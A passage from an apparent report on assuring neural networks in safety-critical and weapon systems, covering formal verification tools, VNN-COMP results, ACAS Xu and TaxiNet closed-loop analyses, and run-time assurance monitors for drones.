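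The strongest reply is to use simulation only as grounds for prior confidence, and to follow it with live trials. If simulations and other evidence make an assessor 90% confident that the notional classifier meets its goal, the conservative method still requires 830 live presentations without an error. These would expose a badly wrong simulator, because a classifier with a true error rate of one in 100 would have only a 0.02% chance of completing them without an error. They protect much less against a smaller mistake in the simulator, because a classifier with an error rate of one in 500, twice the permitted rate, would still have about a 19% chance of passing.

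## Formal verification of a neural network

Trials and simulations only sample a network's possible inputs, so a failure may lie between the samples. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. If f is the trained network, X the set of inputs and Y the set of safe outputs, the property is:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It can report that the property holds, give a counterexample showing that it doesn't, or run out of time.

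The property that researchers prove most often is local robustness, which means that small changes to one image can't change its label. Take a recorded image of a bus, x₀, and recall that the notional classifier's margin is its score for "not a target" minus its score for "target". Local robustness then means:

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then margin(x) > 0

If ε is two grey levels, each pixel can take five values. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, X then contains about 10^2863 images, and a proof covers all of them.

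Attack algorithms search for counterexamples. A common one, projected gradient descent, calculates how to change each pixel to lower the margin, takes a small step in that direction, brings any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back within that limit, and repeats. An input with a negative margin is a counterexample, but one may still exist if the attack fails to find it.

A verifier calculates a value that the margin can't fall below. Suppose the best attack lowers the margin to 0.8 and the verifier shows that the margin is never below −0.3. The true minimum is between the two, so it is not yet known whether the property holds. More computation may raise the verifier's value, and a value above zero proves that the property holds.

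### An example by hand

Consider a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The task is to prove that y is never above 0.6, given that ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, its ReLU is between 0 and 0.5. The largest possible y is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 and the smallest is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. No input can reach the upper bound, because the first neuron outputs 1 only when x = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 0.5.

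The remedy is to split the problem at x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on, and to keep the formulas instead of only the intervals:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the second neuron is off, so y = x, which is between 0 and 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, it is on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The true range of y is 0 to 0.5, which proves that y ≤ 0.6. Splitting with intervals alone would have been less efficient, because the upper bound for the right half is still 1 and that half must be divided into five equal pieces to lower the bound to 0.6.

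### Constraint solving, integer programming and linear bounds

Apart from its ReLUs, a network like this is a set of linear equations, which the standard simplex algorithm handles well. But each ReLU can be on or off, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these choices quickly cause an exponential increase in what a solver has to explore.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a constraint solver that puts off the choices. It treats a ReLU's input and output as two separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. In simplified form, a search for an input that gives y = 0.6 or more in the example might go like this:

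1. Ignoring the second ReLU, the simplex algorithm tries x = 0.6 with that neuron's output at 0, so y is 0.6.
2. The neuron's input is 0.1, so its output should also be 0.1. Correcting it lowers y to 0.5.
3. The solver raises x to 0.7 to bring y back to 0.6, but the neuron's input is now 0.2 and the mismatch returns.
4. After several failed repairs, the solver splits the neuron into its on and off cases. Neither allows y to reach 0.6, so there is no counterexample.

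Reluplex is practical because many ReLUs never need to be split, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one always reaches an answer given enough time. Marabou is Reluplex's successor.

Mixed-integer programming instead gives each neuron that might switch a variable d, which must be 0 for off or 1 for on. If the neuron's input z is between l (negative) and u (positive), four inequalities force its output a to equal ReLU(z):

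a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ud, a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

A general-purpose optimiser then looks for the largest possible y. In the example it would find 0.5 with d at either value.

The most successful current tools use linear bounds and split only when they have to. One of them is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), which a team led from the University of Illinois develops. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between straight lines. In the example, the second neuron's output is at least α(x − 0.5) for any slope α between 0 and 1, so:

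y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

The upper bound is 1 with α = 0, 0.75 with α = 0.5, and 0.5 with α = 1. The last bound proves the property without any split. The tool adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bounds, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. It runs quickly on graphics processors.

If the best slopes don't give tight enough bounds, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits one neuron into on and off cases, calculates bounds for each, drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. The β in the tool's name is a multiplier that adds the constraint from a split to the bounds. In the off case of the example, y = x and 0.5 − x can't be negative, so y ≤ x + β(0.5 − x) for any β that isn't negative. With β = 0 the upper bound is 1, and with β = 1 it is 0.5.

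Each split can double the number of cases, so k neurons that might switch can produce 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout X and need no split. A larger ε leaves fewer of these stable neurons, so stronger claims are harder to prove.

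Memory is another limit. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proposes dividing verification into smaller problems. In a simple version, a verifier shows that the outputs of a network's first half always lie in some set, then shows that the second half is safe for every input from that set.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. A prototype used 45 small neural networks to choose turn advice. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advice. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

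Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write requirements that a pilot would understand. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. Later work checked four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems.

Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier verifiers, but its original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In both 2025 and 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems under a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the network failed the requirement in about a quarter of the problems.

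These results concern the advice a network gives at one moment, not whether an aircraft that follows the advice stays safe. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for proofs about such moving systems.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

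α,β-CROWN won in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These were the best results on some of the benchmarks:

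| Benchmark, 2026 | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Problems solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| CIFAR-100, small colour photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
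| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The best tool solved every problem for the database and streaming networks, which have up to 37 million parameters but few varying inputs. It solved four-fifths of the problems for image classifiers a tenth of that size. Progress on those classifiers is still fast, since the same tool solved only 129 of 200 problems in 2025.

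The properties can be very narrow. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Other benchmarks simplify the network. One replaces most of an object detector with a much smaller network, and another uses vision transformers with only two or three layers. The competition also lets teams tune their tools to the benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN's developers proposed several of them, including CIFAR-100. But the developers removed the CIFAR-100 images that a basic bounding method could already verify, so the tool would score higher on ordinary images.

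Some problems are closer to what a weapons engineer might want to prove about a simple sensor. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, supplied networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems in this set, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

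### What a robustness proof is worth for a target classifier

Certified accuracy summarises local robustness over a test set. It is the share of images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers with methods designed to make such proofs possible. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

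| Images and largest change to each pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 of the brightness range | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary training gives well over 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so making a network's robustness provable greatly reduces its accuracy. A munition's classifier with two labels has an easier task than one with ten, but it could face the same trade-off. An army would have to decide whether protection against tiny changes was worth more mistakes on unaltered images.

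Testers could combine these proofs with a demonstration test, using one image from each of 2,995 independent presentations of lorries and buses. If the classifier labelled every image correctly and a verifier proved every one robust, they could claim with 95% confidence that no more than one presentation in 1,000 would yield an image that the classifier gets wrong, or that someone could make it get wrong by changing pixels by up to ε. This is a stronger claim than the ordinary test supports. With a certified accuracy of 66%, however, about one image in three would be misclassified or not proven robust.

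Even a perfect score would not rule out the more likely mistakes. Turning a bus by ten degrees or warming its engine changes many pixels by far more than two grey levels, so the new image is outside X. Testers would like X to be "all infrared images of a bus", but nobody can write that set as a formula. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call a related difficulty the embedding gap. A requirement concerns things in the world, such as buses and distances, but the verifier needs a statement about the numbers that enter the network. The gap is small for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are already distances, angles and speeds, and very large for a network that takes camera images.

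### When a verifier gives the wrong answer

Most verifiers model a network using exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore calculate different scores for the same image.

This has already caused trouble at VNN-COMP, where in 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, they required the input of a counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly, and re-ran each network on a fixed version of the software. A tool still received full points if its counterexample's output broke the property only when they allowed an error of up to 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise a tool that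 had reported a proof. This rule is sensible for a competition, but an engineer approving a weapon would want to know which answer is right on the weapon's own chip.

One remedy is to prove that a property holds by a larger margin than rounding could remove. If a verifier shows that the margin is always above 0.5, and an engineer shows that rounding on the chip changes it by at most 0.01, the property also holds on the chip. Another remedy is to verify the program that runs on the chip. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers must prove the software implementation correct before using a network in a safety-critical system, and studies tools that can reason about floating-point arithmetic. A proof for the original network also doesn't apply to a compressed copy, because the copy has different parameters.

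Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results from the fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its developer blamed on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, which waste engineers' time, as well as false proofs, which could lead to an unsafe network being put into service.

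False proofs are hard to spot because the organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, another benchmark from α,β-CROWN's developers, addresses this with problems that contain hidden counterexamples. In 2025, all 50 of its problems had one, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and a tool called CORA reported 18.

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark that year, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two contradicted each other at least 19 times. NNV came first on that benchmark under the stricter of two scoring rules. When the organisers allowed a tiny tolerance in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's answers across the competition as wrong. NNV's developers acknowledge that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the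 contradiction. A test team that ran only NNV would not have seen the contradiction.

### Proof certificates and AI-written verifiers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof certificate would make the answer "proved" checkable too. It records the verifier's reasoning in enough detail for a much simpler program to confirm it. For the example network, it would list two cases:

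- Second neuron off: y = x and x ≤ 0.5. A violation needs y > 0.6, so 0.6 < 0.5, which is impossible.
- Second neuron on: y = 0.5. A violation again needs 0.6 < 0.5.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that each leads to a contradiction. Bugs in the search then no longer matter, and because the checker can use exact fractions, neither does rounding in the verifier. But a hard problem may need millions of cases, which makes the certificate very large. A certificate about exact arithmetic also doesn't establish what the weapon's chip will calculate. Researchers have published methods for producing certificates since at least 2022, but VNN-COMP doesn't require them. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal.

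Certificates are becoming more important because AI now writes verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It took second place in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. The organisers recorded no incorrect results from it in the main track, a better record than the winner's. But this is test evidence, and an official would have good reason to ask for more before relying on Vibecheck's proofs.

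*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) makes the general case for formally verifying AI-written code. The usual tool is a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, which checks every logical step of a proof. AI systems can write the proofs as well as the code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave early success rates of 27% with Lean, 44% with the programming language Rust and 82% with Dafny, a language designed for verification. The speaker expected rapid improvement.

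Proving a property of a whole network directly in a proof assistant is much less promising. According to slides from a 2025 talk at the Topos Institute, it is infeasible because networks are massive and have no meaningful parts for a proof to build on. AI-written proofs may be more useful for the certificate checker, which is a short conventional program with a clear specification. If a proof assistant confirmed that the checker never accepts a bad certificate, it would matter much less whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

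### What the US guidebook expects from formal methods

The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing says that formal methods, where they apply, can be expected to give more confidence than testing or a review of the development process. If analysts can identify a combination of outputs that would put a system in a hazardous state, a proof can show that the combination never occurs. For the notional munition, such a combination might be a "target" label for a vehicle outside the authorised area, although ordinary code outside the network could prevent that more simply.

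The guidebook also recommends applying established formal methods to the programs around the network. An engineer can check that the program that cleans the training data produces the format the next program expects, or that parallel parts of the training software never get stuck waiting for each other. These checks are useful because a mistake in data preparation can spoil a network without causing a visible error. The checks don't establish what the network will learn from correctly prepared data.

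Engineers can normally apply formal methods throughout development, starting from a specification of what the software should do. The guidebook's main reservation is that this idea is "meaningless" for machine learning, because a network's behaviour emerges only after training. A network therefore cannot be verified until it has been trained, and every retrained version needs a new proof. Computers can at least repeat the work fairly quickly. At α,β-CROWN's limit of 100 seconds per CIFAR-100 image, one machine could attempt 2,995 images in about 83 hours, compared with the 300 hours of flying needed to collect that many presentations.

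The guidebook's example of scale is Neurify, which verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. Large language models, it notes, are orders of magnitude bigger. The example was already old when the guidebook came out in February 2025. The guidebook does not rank constraint solving, mixed-integer programming and global optimisation, since each suits certain kinds of network. The competition results now give test teams a better starting point, because the leading tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

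Staffing may be a harder problem than software. A test team that reviews a contractor's proof needs to be familiar with the method, according to the guidebook, and a team that produces its own proofs needs expertise. That team must run the verifier and also make the harder judgments of whether X and Y express the requirement, whether the proof covers the network that will fly, and whether ε is large enough to matter.

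## Formal verification of perception and control loops

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN proves a property of one run of a network. In flight the network runs many times, and each output moves the vehicle, which changes the next input. An ACAS Xu network that never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead could still advise a turn too late, or advise a left turn and then a right turn that cancels it. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers must analyse the closed loop, meaning the network together with the aircraft's equations of motion.

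### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state a vehicle could get into:

1. Choose the starting states, such as every position within 4 metres of a runway's centreline.
2. Bound the controller's outputs over that set, using the same methods that verifiers use for a single network.
3. Put the states and outputs through the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state.
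4. Check whether the new set touches an unsafe one, such as the grass beside the runway.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set, until it stops changing or the time of interest ends.

If none of the calculated sets touches the grass, no starting position leads there. If one does, the alarm may be false, because the calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones. This over-approximation can grow at every step.

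Suppose an aircraft is x metres from the centreline of a runway that extends 10 metres to each side, and each second the controller moves it sideways by −0.5x. The distance halves every second, so an aircraft that starts within 4 metres of the centreline is within 0.5 metres after three seconds. A simple interval calculation tracks the range of x, from −4 to 4, and the range of the movement, from −2 to 2, but not the link between them. It therefore allows an aircraft 4 metres to the right to move another 2 metres right. The bound grows to 6 metres, then 9, then 13.5, so after three seconds the calculation can't rule out that the aircraft has left the runway.

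Splitting the runway into cells 1 metre wide fixes this. An aircraft 3 to 4 metres to the right of the centreline moves 1.5 to 2 metres left, ending between 1 and 2.5 metres from it. Rounding that range out to whole cells gives a bound of 3 metres, and the next step reduces the bound to 2 metres, where it stays. This proves that the aircraft remains on the runway, but not that it reaches the centreline. Narrower cells give tighter bounds, but there are more of them to check. With 128 intervals for each variable, two variables need 16,384 cells and five need about 34 billion.

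### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from collisions and worked backwards. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the system's advice, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. They also rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so they could get a network's advice for a whole grid cell by running it once, without having to verify the network itself.

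The analysis divided the possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each kind of advice, and kept only the positions where the network would have given that advice. It repeated this step backwards in time until no positions were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. If the aircraft were that far apart, the program had found a path from a normal start to a collision.

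The program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks without rounding. In one case, a faster aircraft approached from behind, and the system ordered its own aircraft, which was already moving out of the way, to turn back into the intruder's path. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder went from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure. The standard ACAS Xu properties concern advice at a single moment, so proving all of them would not have ruled out either collision.

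Random simulation also found collisions, but not the extreme ones. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, the own aircraft's highest speed in any collision was 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or about 590 to 710 knots. Few uncrewed aircraft fly that fast, and the original networks allowed a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the networks without rounding, although a manufacturer could fly the rounded version. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in under half a second, possibly between checks. Covering the time between checks would mean enlarging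 the sets, which would bring back some over-approximation.

Forward analysis is slower than Bak and Tran's method, but it can include sensor errors and pilot delay, which theirs left out. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran needed about a minute on a 128-processor server to analyse the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same speeds. Neither result establishes safety against an enemy, since a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision can succeed.

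### The missing specification for images

ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds. If a controller uses a camera instead, step 2 of the analysis needs the controller's outputs for every image the camera could take from a given position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that this would require defining, in pixels, every image that looks like a runway. That is as impossible as defining every image of a bus. Checking only small alterations of one recorded image would leave out skid marks and changes in the light.

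Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that became a common test case through DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. TaxiNet uses a picture from a taxiing aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a conventional controller then steers. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used a flight simulator to search for failures, traced their causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures. A proof needs a substitute for the missing set of images, and researchers have tried three: generated images, assumed limits on the network's error, and measured error probabilities.

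### Generated images

Katz and colleagues trained a generative network to produce simulated camera images of the runway. Its four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two latent values that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They fed its output into a small taxiing network that reads greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering command, so ordinary reachability analysis works on it.

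The analysis divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. It proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees settles near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. It was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing steeply away from the centre.

The proof holds only for images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked how much this leaves out by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. The check showed that an alternative generator reproduced the gaps between the centreline dashes but not the dashes themselves, so a proof based on it would have left out much of the runway.

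But the check used the generator's own 10,000 training images, all from one 200-metre stretch in a simulator, so it couldn't reveal missing weather or lighting conditions. After the first verification results, Katz and colleagues also cut the range of the latent values by a fifth because the generator produced odd images at the extremes. They report that this barely affected the distances. Narrowing the range is reasonable if the odd images could never occur, but it also makes the property easier to prove.

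### Contracts on perception error

Engineers use an assume-guarantee contract to avoid modeling the images. They assume a limit on the perception error, prove that the rest of the loop is safe within that limit, and separately check whether the network stays within it.

In the runway example, suppose the controller moves the aircraft by −0.5 times its estimated position, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres. The new distance from the centreline is then at most half the old distance plus 1 metre. An aircraft that starts 4 metres away is within 3 metres after one second, 2.5 after two and 2.25 after three, and the bound approaches 2. If the network makes even one 18-metre error, the contract no longer applies. If the aircraft is 2 metres right of the centreline and the network estimates that it is 16 metres left, the controller will move it 8 metres further right, to the edge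 of the runway.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) works backward from two safety requirements for taxiing to calculate the conditions TaxiNet's estimates must satisfy for the loop to meet them. The loop proof doesn't include the network, so it still holds after retraining, and only the check on the error has to be repeated.

The weak point is checking that the network meets its contract. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images and found average errors of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees, but a contract needs a maximum error. Even a contract requiring only that the network never mistake the left side for the right would fail. They write that TaxiNet makes no such "blatant" errors, but their results include eight, all in the position classes next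 to the centre. A monitor can enforce some contracts during operation. Otherwise, a broken contract leaves engineers with no figure for the remaining risk. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the whole approach in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*.

### Probabilities from observed errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, then counted TaxiNet's mistakes. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified its heading correctly in 67.5% of images, as one wrong heading in 30.4% and as the other in 2.1%. A program called a probabilistic model checker combined these figures with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability of leaving the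 taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees.

The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, and the time doesn't depend on the size of the network. Calculating confidence intervals was much harder, and Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours. The intervals also left out kinds of mistakes that never appeared in the data. For example, TaxiNet made no mistakes of one kind in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%.

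The method assumes that the test images are independent and representative, and that conditions won't change. Watson and colleagues showed how much the last assumption matters by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified headings correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline in 40 steps, if it had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead:

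| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark throughout | 55% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 31% |

The pooled figure is ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for the dark. Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the risk in each stage is at most ε, whatever the conditions, the risk over k stages is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For example, if the risk in each of ten stages is at most 1%, the overall risk is at most 9.6%.

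Peper and colleagues take the error ranges in their model from confidence intervals, and the model checker uses the worst values in each range. They assume engineers know the controller and the equations of motion exactly. For their synthetic navigation task, they divided the map into 576 tiles and collected 200 position estimates in each. The model guaranteed at least a 58% chance of success in conditions where every simulated run succeeded, so the over-approximation was large. In another test, halving the width of the tiles raised the guarantee for the same system from 4% to over 99.9%.

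Peper and colleagues' second figure, the confidence that the model fits a new environment, was between 65% and 78% when conditions stayed the same. It dropped to zero in ten environments with a large added error, where the success rate was between 3% and 51%. The team excluded smaller shifts because it couldn't tell whether the model still applied, but those are the cases where a tester would most need to know. The figure is also a median over the tiles, so the model could fit badly in many of them. On the simulated car, the 99.9% guarantee applied to two starting points near the top of the hill, with the car already at or close to its maximum speed.

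Testers can also sample whole runs without using the model. *SAVER* (2024) needed 381 simulated runs of a taxiing aircraft to estimate its probability of finishing within any chosen distance of the centreline, to within 10 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. The requirement was a 90% chance of being within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing. The aircraft failed it when it started 5 metres off the line with noise in its camera images.

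### Evidence from civil aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, published a study with Collins Aerospace in April 2023 on formal methods for learned components. They tested a network that estimates bearing life, like those Collins supplied to VNN-COMP, and showed that formal methods, with some statistical support, could provide evidence of its stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance, so the network doesn't control an aircraft. It also doesn't take camera images as inputs. The study left larger networks and high-dimensional inputs to future research. Its results feed into MLEAP, a research project that EASA launched in May 2022, whose test cases include drone collision avoidance and visual maintenance inspection.

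*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) set out Collins's view of what was ready for certification. In that view, simple networks could qualify even for the most critical functions if they had a few numerical inputs with known limits, "not images". Perception networks were the hardest to verify because they were large and lacked requirements. Formal analysis had already found unintended behaviour in a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

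Cofer also described Collins's plans for DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, which combines learned networks with symbolic reasoning. The intended uses include autonomous surveillance and reconnaissance. The plans rely on contracts between components, with checks during design and in operation. A prover can analyse the symbolic part, but a neural network that processes camera images for it still needs its own contract.

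Certification standards are also unfinished. In August 2025, the joint committee of two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), was aiming for a June 2026 release of its guidelines for machine learning in aircraft. Kirov, in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, expects formal methods to play a large part in approving such systems. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis, targeted for June 2027, of what the guidelines lack for reinforcement learning. Learned flight policies may therefore have to wait longer for detailed civil guidance, as they do under the Pentagon's manual.

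### What this means for target recognition

For the notional munition, closed-loop proofs can be more useful for steering than for recognition. If engineers assume that the tracker's estimate of a vehicle's position is never wrong by more than 3 metres, reachability analysis might prove that the munition stays inside its authorised area. The guidance can use each new image to correct earlier steering errors, but nothing can correct a false label after impact. A contract for the classifier would have to assume that it almost never labels a bus as a target, which is what testers are trying to demonstrate.

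Using generated images would take much more work for the munition than it did for taxiing. The munition's camera might produce 4,096 pixels instead of 128, and the generator would have to draw four types of vehicle against four backgrounds, with and without smoke. Testers would also need evidence that the generator could draw the unusual buses that the classifier misclassifies, which may be missing from the generator's training data.

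Probabilistic models could help convert error rates for single images into error rates for whole engagements, but the result depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose the munition attacks only after three "target" labels in a row, and the classifier mislabels a certain bus as a target in 10% of images. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in 1,000. If a hot engine causes the error, it will probably affect all three images, and the chance is closer to one in ten. The TaxiNet models draw a new error at every step, so a similar model of the munition would give one in 1,000. Testers can avoid the problem by recording complete approaches and counting how many end in a false target, but this takes as many trials as an ordinary demonstration test.

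## Run-time monitors and backup controllers

When engineers can't prove that a learned component is safe, they can surround it with simpler parts that they can check. In this approach, called run-time assurance, the learned component normally controls the vehicle. A monitor checks for danger, and a switch hands control to a trusted backup when the monitor detects any. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about a standard for such designs.

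The safety argument covers only the monitor, the switch and the backup, so it holds whatever the network commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the argument gets no harder as the network grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the network. This is a large advantage because retraining invalidates much of the evidence from testing and formal proof.

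### One decision cycle

Suppose a learned flight policy is flying a drone towards the edge of its authorised area. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The sensors measure the drone's position and speed.
2. The learned policy proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
3. The monitor predicts the drone's position and speed a tenth of a second later if it obeys.
4. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the drone inside the area from that predicted state.
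5. If it could, the switch passes on the policy's command. Otherwise it passes on the backup's command, which is to brake.

The monitor has to check more than whether the drone is inside the area. A drone one metre from the edge at 20 metres a second has broken no rule yet, but nothing can stop it in time. Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the drone inside the area indefinitely. If x is the current state, u the proposed command and F(x, u) the next state, the rule is:

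accept u only if F(x, u) is in S

A drone that starts in S never leaves it. Every command the monitor accepts leads to another state in S, and when the monitor rejects a command, the backup controller keeps the drone in S by definition.

Engineers can compute S in advance, for example by reachability analysis, or the onboard computer can simulate the backup controller's manoeuvre in every cycle. Simulation suits complicated vehicles better, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

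### The latest moment to switch

A drone with speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). If d is the distance to the boundary, the drone is in S when:

d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 20 metres a second, with a braking limit of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 40 metres. The monitor applies this condition to the predicted state, so the distance at which it steps in depends on the command:

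| Proposed command for the next 0.1 seconds | Distance covered | Stopping distance afterwards | Monitor accepts the command if the boundary is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 2.0 m | 42.0 m | 44.05 m away |
| Hold speed | 2.0 m | 40.0 m | 42 m away |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 2.0 m | 38.0 m | 40 m away |

At 43 metres, the drone may hold its speed but not accelerate fully.

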